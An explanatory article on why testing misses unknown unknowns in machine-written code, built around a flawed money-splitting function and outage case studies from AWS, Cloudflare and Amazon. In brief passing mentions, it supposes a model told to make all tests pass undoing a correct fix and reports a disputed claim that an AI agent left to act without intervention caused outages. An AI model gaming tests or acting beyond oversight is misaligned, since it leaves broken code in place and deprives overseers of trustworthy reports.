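# Unknown unknowns in software testing and what can be verified before machine-written code is released

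## What is being checked before release, and what an unknown unknown is

Software verification means checking whether a program does what it should, preferably before anyone depends on it. People usually do this by testing, which means running the program and looking at the results, and by review, which means reading the code. Mathematical proof is much rarer. Each method finds some mistakes and misses others. Engineers call a missed mistake an unknown unknown if it is of a kind that nobody involved thought to check for.

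The problem is as old as programming, but it now commonly arises when a person asks an AI model for code. The model returns the code with passing tests and a tidy explanation. The person, who did not write the code and may have only ten minutes to review it, has to decide whether to release it, meaning to let it run where its mistakes have consequences.

### A function that divides money

Suppose the request was for a function, `split(total, weights)`, that divides a whole number of cents among several recipients in proportion to their weights. Most sums do not divide evenly, so the function has to round, and the parts still have to add up to the total. A model could quite plausibly return this:

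```
def split(total, weights):
    W = sum(weights)
    parts = [(2*total*w + W) // (2*W) for w in weights]
    parts[-1] += total - sum(parts)
    return parts
```

The double slash means division rounded down to a whole number. If W is the sum of the weights, the exact share for a recipient of weight w is total × w / W. Adding one half and rounding down gives the nearest whole cent (exact halves go up), and `(2*total*w + W) // (2*W)` does this without fractions. The next line adds any difference left by rounding to the last part.

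Suppose 100 cents are split over three equal weights. W is 3, and each part comes to 203 // 6, which is 33. Those parts total 99, so the last part gets the missing cent and the result is 33, 33, 34. This is correct, and it is roughly the example anyone would try first.

When 2 cents are split over four equal weights, each exact share is half a cent, which the formula rounds up to 1 (8 // 8). The four parts then total 4 cents, so the last part is reduced by the extra 2. The result is 1, 1, 1, −1, and in a payout the fourth recipient would owe a cent.

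With four equal weights, 2 cents is the only non-negative total that makes the last part negative, but the problem also occurs with other weights and larger totals. Each rounding can add at most half a cent, so the first n − 1 of n recipients can together get up to (n − 1)/2 cents too much. The last part is negative whenever that excess is larger than the last recipient's exact share. For example, splitting 100 cents by the weights 67, 67, 65 and 1 gives 34, 34, 33 and −1. Splitting 150 cents by a hundred equal weights gives ninety-nine parts of 2 cents and one of −48.

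### Faults, failures and deciding what is right

A fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is wrong behaviour when the code runs. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault dormant until something activates it. The rounding rule in `split` was already faulty during the 100-cent call, and nothing about that call would have shown it. (They keep the word "error" for the wrong internal state between fault and failure; most programmers use it for any mistake.)

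A program can be wrong by its specification or by the intent behind it. A specification is a statement of what the program must do, in ordinary language or in logic. Intent is what the people who asked for the program want, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The definition of failure in Avižienis and colleagues covers both: a system fails when it departs from its specification, and also when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The failure in `split` could be either kind. If the specification reads "round each part to the nearest cent and let the last part absorb the difference", then 1, 1, 1, −1 meets the specification but is not what anyone who wanted money divided intended.

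A short request to a model leaves a lot of this open, and the model has to guess. *The Specification Spectrum* (Livshits, 2026) adds that programmers have always worked this way to some extent. Someone who uses an outside library rarely reads its code and relies instead on a sparse description and many unwritten assumptions.

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output for a given input is correct. It may be a formula, an older version of the program, or a person with a calculator. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's work in 1978. They compare real oracles with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, which nobody has outside trivial cases. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct outputs and complete if it accepts all of them.

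The natural oracle for `split` adds up the parts and compares the sum with the total. It is complete, since every right answer adds up, but it is not sound, because 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 is also 2. A cruder oracle that rejects only crashes would also accept that result. Where no automatic oracle is good enough, Barr and colleagues fall back on a person, who brings expectations that no document contains. Most people would immediately object to the −1, but only if somebody runs that case and shows them the result.

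### What a test, a review and a proof do

SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as running a program on a finite set of cases chosen from a usually infinite set of possible ones. Each test pairs an input with an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the program's output is acceptable. A passing test directly shows only that the program gave an acceptable answer on that input under those conditions, and any broader conclusion is an inference.

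In a review, a person or a model reads the code and judges it against their understanding of its purpose. The code specifies what the program does for every input, so a reader could spot a fault that no test has triggered. But in practice readers trace only the few cases they think of.

A proof is a logical argument, which a tool can check step by step, that the code meets a written specification on every input the specification covers. The specification has to come first, and it limits how useful the proof is. For `split`, it is easy to prove that the parts add up to the total whenever the weights do not sum to zero, because the final adjustment forces them to. This holds even for the weights 1, 1, 1, −1.

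### The size of the input space

Testing every possible input can take too long even for a single arithmetic circuit. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) described a newly installed computer at his university in Eindhoven that had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. The number of possible multiplications is finite, 2^54, but at some tens of microseconds each, running them all would take more than 10,000 years. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he gave a figure of 30,000 years for the same machine because he assumed a slower speed.

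Testing every input is impractical even on modern hardware. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests per second, testing them all would take around 10^22 years. `split` with four weights takes five integers, so it has 2^320 possible inputs if those integers are 64-bit.

Dijkstra accepted that the multiplier will only ever perform a tiny fraction of those multiplications. But he argued that the untested ones still matter, because nobody knows beforehand which ones it will need, and a programmer who writes "the product" in a program is relying on all of them. He also had little faith in sampling, since a sample can miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...", which became the most quoted remark in the field. His alternative was to reason from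 the program's structure instead of treating it as a black box. In *Structured programming* he even held that a proof of correctness should depend on the program text alone.

The remark is a little too strong as a universal statement. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne points out that testing every input does establish correctness for a function with a small finite set of inputs, and that even when there are infinitely many, tests establish correctness for the inputs tested. A programmer could check a calendar function on every date within 10,000 years of today, about seven million dates, and claim correctness for that range.

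Exhaustive testing also works on `split`, but only partly. Testing every total from 0 to 100 cents with every number of equal weights from one to ten takes 1,010 calls, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. These include the call with 2 cents and four weights, but all 1,010 pass if the oracle only compares sums. Exhaustive testing covers every input in the range, but it doesn't help a tester who never considered that a part could be negative.

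### Known gaps and unknown unknowns

Suppose a billing program has never run on 29 February. If someone has listed leap years as untested, that is a known gap, and the team can write the test or decide to skip it because they will retire the program before 2028. If nobody thought of leap years, any fault in how the program handles them is an unknown unknown. The code is the same in both cases, so the distinction depends on what the people working on it had thought of.

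Phillip Armour made this distinction in a 2000 column for Communications of the ACM, as part of what he called the five orders of ignorance. In first-order ignorance, a person knows what to ask but not the answer, while in second-order ignorance, the person doesn't know what to ask either. Armour gave no example of his own second-order ignorance because he would have had to know what he was missing.

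Someone who accepts `split` after the 100-cent test might well note that they haven't tried weights that sum to zero, which would make the division fail. That is a known gap and is quick to close. The negative part is an unknown unknown because nobody has thought to check for it. Once someone has seen it, it becomes an ordinary test case, and it is hard to imagine having missed it. The boundary between known gaps and unknown unknowns is not perfectly sharp, since a reviewer who wrote "rounding odd for tiny amounts?" would have partly identified the problem.

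The distinction matters for a release because the two call for different work. In a later column, *Testing*, Armour observes that the checks of what a system should do form a finite set, however large, while the things it might do but should not are practically endless. Passing the first kind of check confirms what the team believed, but passing the second gives only weak assurance because the tester did not know what to look for. He also suggests that a team with no efficient method for finding its missing questions can always build the system and learn them from the customer.

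Passing tests are poor evidence that code is correct if the tests leave out the same cases as the code. As Livshits explains, if the developer and the model both forget an edge case, such as an empty list or an integer too large for its type, the unit test (a small test of one function) passes even though the code is broken.

### Why it matters that a machine wrote the code

Nothing so far depends on AI, and a human could have written `split`. One thing AI changes is the amount of code. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to a stock-market filing described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. From July to September, the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. These are a vendor's figures about its own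 product. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a "contribution", and that Anthropic concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Google said in April that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, but EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that nobody has measured the share across the industry.

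Writing more code does not necessarily lower its quality. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that Pichai told an interviewer about the four weeks after the launch of Argon, a coding agent that Google uses internally. He said engineers submitted 30 per cent more changes in that period and reversed about a third fewer. That is encouraging, but engineers reverse a change after somebody notices a problem, and a dormant fault can go unnoticed for longer than four weeks.

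A larger volume of code also makes the reader's job harder, because a program with more components is less likely to be entirely correct. Dijkstra reckoned that if each component is right with probability p, a program of N components is right with a probability of something like p^N. At 99 per cent per component, a hundred components give about 37 per cent and a thousand give about 0.004 per cent. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the result calls for some caution.

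The other change is that the reviewer did not share the author's reasoning. Chacón Sartori (2025) argues in *Architectures of Error* that human and machine mistakes can look alike but have different causes. Human mistakes come from limits of memory and attention, while machine mistakes come from statistical patterns. If so, a reviewer's sense of where colleagues make mistakes may not apply to machine-written code. This argument is philosophical rather than empirical.

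*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a user who asked Claude for help after the firm's plagiarism detector crashed. Claude blamed a recursive function (one that calls itself), which can exhaust memory if the calls go too deep, and submitted a long rewrite with a detailed explanation that the tool's author found plausible. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. The original function had been safe because its inputs never let it go more than a few levels deep. The author knew this, but Claude either missed or discounted it. The real cause was a pair of file names that differed only in capitalization, on a Mac that treated them as the same file. The existing unit tests failed on the rewrite, so ordinary checks were enough to catch the error in this case.

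## Which errors ordinary tests do not anticipate

The bad rewrite of the plagiarism detector failed tests that already existed. Faults that the tests miss are harder to deal with. A tester chooses an input, the conditions for running the program, what to observe about the run, and the expected answer to compare it with. A fault can go undetected because any of these choices is wrong, or because the tester has the wrong idea of what the program is for.

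Errors that ordinary tests do not anticipate can be grouped into six classes: inputs nobody imagined, wrong expected answers, missing or misread requirements, faults that depend on timing or accumulated state, changes in the environment, and properties that no output shows. This is a working classification, and many real failures fit two classes. It is still useful for deciding whether to release code, because each class needs a different extra check.

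### Inputs nobody imagined

Whoever asked for `split` was probably thinking of payments, but someone will eventually use it for a refund and pass it a negative total. Splitting 5 cents over two equal weights gives 3 and 2, but splitting −5 cents gives −2 and −3, because the formula rounds halves up, which for negative numbers means towards zero. After a payment and a full refund, the first recipient has kept a cent and the second has lost one, even though the shares in each call add up to the correct total.

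A conventional suite misses this because it contains only the inputs its author thought of. Measuring code coverage doesn't help either, since `split` has no branches and the 100-cent test already runs every line. Generated inputs could find the problem if the tester also stated a rule, such as that a refund must exactly reverse the payment, and let the generator produce negative totals.

Models seem prone to this kind of omission. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) analysed 86,726 programs that seven models had written for programming-contest problems and that either failed to compile or broke down while running. The code often lacked basic input checks, such as a limit on how much data to read. The models were mostly small or old by late-2026 standards (GPT-4.1-mini was one of the larger ones), so the frequencies probably don't carry over to current systems. About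 three in five of the programs did not compile, so nobody could release them by accident. The study deliberately left out programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, because classifying those requires judging what the program was meant to do. This is reasonable for a study of this size, but it excludes most of the errors that matter here.

### A wrong expected answer

A programmer who wants tests for `split` quickly might run it on several inputs and record the results as the expected answers. Suppose one of the recorded answers is 1, 1, 1, −1, which is wrong. The test passes while the fault remains, but fails if someone later repairs the function so that it returns 1, 1, 0, 0. A programmer in a hurry, or a model instructed to make all the tests pass, may well undo the repair.

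A test only checks whether the output matches the expected answer, so rerunning it cannot show that the expected answer is wrong. A second oracle can reveal the error, such as the rule "no recipient of a positive total gets a negative part". The second oracle has to be independent. If the same person or model misunderstood the rounding rule and then wrote both the code and the expected answers, the two will agree even though both are wrong.

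### A missing or misread requirement

Sometimes the code and the tests are both correct for a task the requester didn't intend. Suppose the weights in the request were 30 and 20, and the requester meant percentages, with the other half of the money staying in the company. If the model treats the weights as relative shares, `split(100, [30, 20])` returns 60 and 40 instead of the intended 30 and 20. The check that the parts add up to the total still passes because it assumes the same reading.

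A requirement can also be missing. `split` always gives leftover cents to the last recipient, so if the same three people share 100 cents every day in the same order, the third person gets the extra cent every time. This may not matter to them, but if it does, the tests won't reveal the problem, because testers derive tests from the requirements and no requirement covers how leftover cents are shared over repeated splits.

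The best check for this class of error is to go back to the people who wanted the program, preferably with worked examples that include awkward cases. Most people would immediately object to 60 and 40, although they might have approved the sentence "divides the total in proportion to the weights" without questioning it.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies, which most often reported functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. It also describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models for code. The respondents found syntax errors easy to spot and fix. They had more trouble diagnosing misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases, which resemble the mistakes developers make themselves. Misunderstandings were also the hardest to repair, because the code was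 so far from the request that people had to prompt the model again or rewrite a lot by hand. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect, since a compiler can detect a syntax error but not a missing requirement.

### Order, load and accumulated state

A race condition is a fault that causes a failure only when events happen in a particular order. Suppose two payout jobs share an account that holds 100 cents. Each job reads the balance and pays out 80 cents if the balance is high enough. If one job finishes before the other starts, the second job reads a balance of 20 cents and pays nothing. If both jobs read the balance before either pays, both pay, and the account ends up 60 cents overdrawn.

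Tests usually run one job at a time on a fresh database, so they miss errors that occur only when the steps of two jobs interleave in a particular order. Running both jobs together is of limited help, because two jobs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways and an otherwise idle test machine tends to repeat the same few. Tests can also miss errors that appear only under heavy load or after a long time running. For example, a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second overflows after about 248 days of continuous running, and hardly any tests run that long.

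Several other checks can find these faults. Some test tools control the order of events and try unusual orders. A model checker works through every possible order in a simplified description of the system. Load tests and long runs can find some of the remaining faults. If a fault depends on a counter reaching its limit, starting the test with the counter near that limit is much faster than waiting for it to get there.

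### The DynamoDB disruption of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a race condition at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, made the database service DynamoDB unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Because the service runs behind a very large, changing set of machines, AWS automated the updating of its DNS records. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the machines to use and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, run independently in separate locations and apply the plans to endpoints, the names customers connect to.

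An Enactor checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One check is normally enough because applying a plan takes little time, but that night one Enactor had unusually long delays. The table shows what followed. The plan numbers are invented, and A and B are the two Enactors.

| Event | Plan at the regional endpoint |
|---|---|
| A checks that its plan, 10, is newer than the last one applied, 9. | 9 |
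| A is held up retrying other endpoints, while the Planner produces plans 11 to 30. | 9 |
| B applies plan 30 to every endpoint and starts deleting old plans. | 30 |
| A reaches the regional endpoint and writes plan 10, relying on its earlier check. | 10 |
| B's clean-up deletes plan 10 because it is much older than plan 30. | none |

Deleting the plan removed every address for the regional endpoint, and new connections began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a newer plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m.

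Each step was sensible on its own. Enactor A had checked its plan, and Enactor B was right to delete old ones. Tests with one Enactor, or with two running at normal speed, would pass. A test that could catch the error would pause one Enactor between its check and its write, let another apply a much newer plan and clean up, and then confirm that the endpoint still had addresses. That test is easy to write now that the failure is known. Beforehand, a model checker with the general rule that the endpoint must never be empty was more likely to find the error, because nobody would have had to think of this particular delay. Somebody would still have had to include the clean-up in the model, and it would be easy to leave out as housekeeping.

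The disruption continued after DNS was repaired. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, manages its physical servers through leases that it must keep renewing, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. During the outage the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to re-establish them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers restricted incoming work and restarted machines selectively, and had all the leases back by 5:28 a.m. A backlog of network settings then delayed new virtual machines, and EC2 did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m.

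This second failure depended on load and accumulated state. The lease system could handle its ordinary work, but not the work that built up during two and a half hours without a database. AWS already tested at scale, and promised an additional test suite for the recovery process. It also switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race condition and added protection against incorrect plans. AWS did not attribute any of this to AI-written code.

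### A changed environment or dependency

Unchanged code can stop working when something it depends on changes, such as a library, a database or another team's service. Test suites usually run against copies or stand-ins that behave as these dependencies did when the tests were set up, so the tests keep passing after the real dependencies change.

Models may be at a particular disadvantage here. In IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, Spiros Xanthos, the founder of Resolve AI, says that most of the context a model needs is in the live systems and cannot be seen from the code. He has an interest in this claim because he sells AI tools to the engineers who run such systems, but the claim is hard to dispute. New employees also lack this context.

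To catch these errors, a team can rerun the tests against the real dependency whenever the program or the dependency changes. It can also make the program check what it receives and fall back to something safe. The second approach doesn't require anyone to know about the change in advance.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that stands between many websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, much of that network began returning error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions that was not directly related to web traffic.

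One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file that lists its "features", the traits of a request that it considers. A database query regenerated this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying its database. This had always worked because the account that ran the query could see only one table with that name.

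At 11:05 UTC, engineers began gradually changing the permissions, which made the underlying tables visible as well. The query now returned duplicates, and the file grew past 200 features, a limit that programmers had set so that the software could reserve memory in advance. Normal use was about 60, so the limit must have looked generous. Two copies of 60 features would still have fitted, but Cloudflare says only that the number of rows more than doubled. The newer version of its traffic software could not handle the resulting error and stopped. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors.

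The first errors reached customers at 11:28. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, coincidentally went down too. The engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24 and put an old one in place, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

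The outage is an example of a changed dependency, since neither the query nor the traffic software had changed. A useful test would have run the query under the new permissions and compared the result with the old list, but the people changing the permissions would have had to know that the query existed and what assumptions it relied on. A more general test would have given the traffic software a file with 201 features and checked that it kept using the last good file. The programmers had clearly anticipated oversized files, because they set a limit, but the gap was in what the software did when a file exceeded it. Cloudflare planned, among other remedies, to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. It did not attribute the outage to AI-written code.

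Microsoft's outage of November 2026 may be of the same type. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that a network change exposed an existing defect in a fix from the summer. Microsoft had not blamed AI-written code when Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* covered the outage.

### Properties that no output shows

A program can return the right answer to every input and still be unfit for release. Suppose a function compares an access code with the stored code letter by letter and stops at the first difference. It accepts the right code and rejects all others. But a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to reject than one without, so an attacker who can measure the time can work out the code one letter at a time. For eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 208 different guesses instead of about 209 billion. In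 practice the attacker has to repeat each guess many times because network delays vary, but the weakness is still serious.

A test that compares outputs cannot detect that a program's running time depends on the secret code, even if it tries all 209 billion codes. Someone has to measure the time or read the program. Comparing outputs also misses private data that ends up in a log and memory that the program never releases. Automatic code analysis can find some of these problems, at least of the kinds its makers knew about.

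Some evidence suggests that generated code often has weaknesses of this sort. Gao and colleagues cite an early study of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which about 40 per cent of the generated code had security vulnerabilities. IT Brew reports that Veracode, which sells security testing, put the figure for AI-generated code at 45 per cent. A crafted input can expose many of these vulnerabilities in the output, but in ordinary use the code produces normal results.

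### Why the dangerous cases cannot be listed

Car makers have a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. An automatic braking system, for example, may work exactly as designed and still mistake a metal sign above the road for an obstacle. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous.

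| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tested or analysed, and acceptable | Identified as hazardous, so engineers can change the design or restrict its use |
| Unknown | Nobody has thought of it, but it would do no harm | Nobody has thought of it, and it would be hazardous |

The aim is to shrink both groups of unsafe scenarios, known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can reduce the known group in the ordinary way, by changing the system and testing it again. They have to try to find the unknown ones through some kind of search, such as long drives on public roads or simulations with randomly varied conditions.

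Nobody can list the scenarios in the unknown unsafe group, because writing one down makes it known. The −1 from `split` moved to the known unsafe group as soon as somebody saw it, and a repair would make that case known and safe. The list of known scenarios grew by one, but this gives little indication of how many others are left. Engineers also cannot go through all possible scenarios and cross off the known ones, because weather, light, road layout and other people's behaviour can combine in a seemingly endless number of ways.

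The same limit applies to the six classes of error. A team can use them to think of useful questions, such as "what does this code assume about its database?", and may well find a fault by answering them. But the team could ask such a question for every class and still overlook the one assumption that fails.

### What is known about AI-written code and outages

Very few public accounts trace an outage to code that a model wrote. The best-known dispute concerns Amazon's retail website in early March 2026, when shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, in one case for six hours. The Financial Times saw internal documents about the incidents, and other outlets relayed its account. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the documents described a "trend of incidents" over several months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many other things,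 and connected them with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in a single week. According to the Financial Times, someone deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting it was written for.

Amazon publicly disputed this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. It also denied the Financial Times' report that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools.

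The two accounts conflict less than the headlines did. A change an engineer makes on a model's advice is AI-assisted, even if a human typed every character. The document described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but Amazon's reply addressed only outages within about a week. Calling the cause "unrelated to AI" seems a stretch when the engineer was following an AI tool's advice, though it is fair to say that a safer system would have contained the mistake. Without the documents, an outsider can't settle much more than this. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on other internal documents, also links one outage to Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q. It reports that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, with two reviews for each change.

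A similar disagreement arose over outages at AWS. The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervention, causing two small and "entirely foreseeable" outages. Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS.

Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that technical teams in November 2026 were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had uncovered, and that some of the fixes caused outages. AI's part in these outages was finding old flaws, so they are not evidence about the quality of the code that models write.

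Surveys give much higher numbers, but the best-known ones come from companies that sell a remedy. Undo, which makes debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81 per cent had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. The leaders also said that 35 per cent of AI-generated code went live before their teams fully understood it. "Linked to" is a loose term, and large companies with complicated software have incidents anyway. If a model writes most of a company's code, most of the company's incidents will involve that code even if the model makes no more mistakes than people did.

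New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, surveyed engineering leaders about AI-generated and human code. According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, the leaders rated AI-generated code higher at review, but it had almost twice as many critical problems once it was running. Its weak spots were edge cases, simultaneous operations, outdated calls to other software and complicated changes of state, which match the classes of unimagined inputs, timing and changed dependencies fairly well. However, colleagues had reviewed the human code, while most teams said they often released AI-generated code without checking it line by line. Some of the difference may therefore come from the missing review rather than the model.

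## Choosing tests and measuring how much they miss

Anyone releasing `split` has to decide which inputs to try and when to stop. The easiest way to choose is to think about the inputs. Other methods take more work, and either measure how good the tests are or generate new ones automatically.

### Input classes and boundary values

A tester usually starts by dividing the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, and tests one or two from each. For `split`, the total can be positive, zero or negative, and it may or may not divide evenly. There can be one recipient or many, with weights that are equal, unequal or zero. Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a class, such as writing "less than" where they meant "less than or equal to", so testers add boundary values, the inputs on and next to each edge.

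Sorting inputs into classes is useful mainly because the tester has to list the kinds of input before seeing any results. A class for zero weights can expose the fault in `split`. Dividing 1 cent by the weights 1, 1 and 0 gives 1, 1 and −1, because both half-cents round up and the recipient with zero weight is charged the extra cent. The test exposes the fault only if the zero comes last and the total is odd. A total of 100 cents gives the correct result, 50, 50 and 0.

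Boundary values can also miss a fault that lies between them. Suppose the tester uses four equal weights and picks totals around two edges that seem to matter, zero and one cent per recipient. The totals are −1, 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5, and all six results look reasonable (3 cents come out as 1, 1, 1, 0). The only total that fails is 2, which is half a cent each. That is an edge for code that rounds, but most people wouldn't think of it.

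Combining classes also multiplies the number of cases to test. Five kinds of total, four kinds of weights and three numbers of recipients already make 60 combinations, and a fault may appear only in a particular one. If all the weights are positive and the total is zero or more, `split` never returns a negative part for three recipients or fewer. Two roundings can together add at most one cent, and the last recipient's own share, however small, keeps the result above −1 cent, so in whole cents it is at least zero. A tester who stops at three recipients therefore can't find the fault with such inputs.

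### Coverage

Suppose the tester chooses three tests: dividing 100 cents over the weights 1, 1, 1 gives 33, 33, 34; dividing 10 cents over 1, 2, 2 gives 2, 4, 4; and dividing 100 cents over 1, 1 gives 50, 50. All three results are correct. The tester now needs to know how much of the program the tests exercised.

Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a test suite runs. Statement coverage counts lines. Branch coverage is stricter and requires each decision to go both ways. If a program has an "if" with no "else", one test that meets the condition can run every line, but branch coverage also requires a test that doesn't meet it.

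Suppose someone later adds two lines at the top of `split` so that a refund exactly reverses a payment:

```
if total < 0:
    return [-p for p in split(-total, weights)]
```

The three tests still pass, but a coverage report now marks the second line as never run. The tester learns that none of the tests cover refunds, even if they had never thought about refunds. This is a reliable way to find gaps, since no test can detect a fault in a line it doesn't run.

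The original `split` has no such lines, and the three tests reach full coverage. They still miss the fault, because `split` lacks code to deal with too much rounding up, and a coverage tool cannot count lines that nobody wrote. Coverage also doesn't depend on the expected answers, so it would still be 100 per cent if the tester deleted all three and kept only the calls. High coverage is therefore not much of a reason to stop writing tests, although low coverage is a good reason to write more.

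### Mutation testing

Mutation testing deals with the second of these weaknesses. A tool makes a small change to a copy of the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests on that copy, called a mutant. The mutant is killed if at least one test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Here are five possible mutants of `split`: remove "+ W" from the formula, change it to "− W", delete the final adjustment, subtract the leftover instead of adding it, and give the leftover to the first recipient instead of the last. The 100-cent test over three equal weights kills the last four. Removing "+ W" makes the function round down instead of to the nearest cent, but changes none of the three results, so that mutant survives and the score is 80 per cent.

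| Call | `split` as written | Without "+ W" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 over 1, 1, 1 | 33, 33, 34 | 33, 33, 34 |
| 10 over 1, 2, 2 | 2, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 4 |
| 100 over 1, 1 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 100 over 2, 1 | 67, 33 | 66, 34 |
| 2 over 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 2 |

The surviving mutant shows that no test checks the rounding, which coverage did not reveal. Adding the fourth call in the table as a test, with 67 and 33 as the expected answer, kills the mutant and raises the mutation score to 100 per cent, but `split` still has its fault.

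Unlike the original, the mutant never produces a negative part from a positive total and ordinary weights, because rounding down can't allocate more than the total. It has a different problem, which is that one person gets both cents. A tester who carefully considered which version was right might have found the original's fault. But the mutation score doesn't require that comparison, because a mutation tool treats the current behaviour as correct and only checks whether the tests fail when that behaviour changes.

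Mutation testing also has practical drawbacks. The tool has to run the tests again for every mutant, and no test can kill a mutant that behaves exactly like the original code. For example, a mutant that computes `total*2*w` instead of `2*total*w` gives the same result on every input. Somebody may have to read the surviving mutants to tell these from real gaps in the tests.

### Property-based testing

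In the methods described so far, someone has to choose each input and work out the right answer. In property-based testing, the tester instead states a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs to try to break it. When an input breaks the rule, the tool usually tries simpler versions of that input until it can't find a simpler failure, so the tester gets a short example.

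The final adjustment in `split` guarantees that the parts sum to the total, so testing that rule, the natural first choice, would add nothing even with a million generated inputs. The rule "if the total and the weights are not negative, no part is negative" fails when `split` divides 2 cents over four equal weights. Thinking of the rule that a payout should never be negative is much easier for the tester than imagining that input.

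How quickly the tool finds a failure depends on how it generates inputs. With four equal weights and a total chosen at random from 0 to 1,000 cents, only one of the 1,001 possible totals fails, so 100 inputs would find it about one time in ten. With a hundred equal weights, 1,225 of the 5,000 totals below 5,000 cents fail, so 100 inputs would almost certainly include one. Many tools therefore favour small numbers and other values likely to cause failures, but a tester who restricts the generator to "realistic" payments may exclude the inputs that fail.

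A stronger rule requires every part to be within one cent of the recipient's exact share. This rejects both 1, 1, 1, −1 and the mutant's 0, 0, 0, 2. A rule can also compare two calls when nobody knows the right answer to either. For example, doubling all the weights should leave the parts unchanged, and it does.

This method can't reveal a violation of a rule that nobody stated. If the requester meant the weights 30 and 20 as percentages, the result of 60 and 40 is wrong but still satisfies every rule above. The tester can also copy the program's fault into a rule. The program will always satisfy a rule that recomputes each part with the program's own formula and then adjusts the last part.

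### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on generated inputs, often millions of them, to provoke failures. The tester often doesn't state any rule about the output, so the fuzzer records crashes, hangs and memory errors, which are wrong in almost any program. Many fuzzers use coverage as a guide. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and tries small variations of it. This helps it get past input checks that random data would rarely pass.

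A fuzzer would quickly crash `split` with weights that sum to zero, which is the known gap, and with an empty list of weights, which has no last part to adjust. The second crash may well be one that nobody had anticipated. The fuzzer wouldn't report the weights 1, 1, 1, −1, because the program finishes normally. Coverage guidance doesn't help, since every input that doesn't crash runs the same lines.

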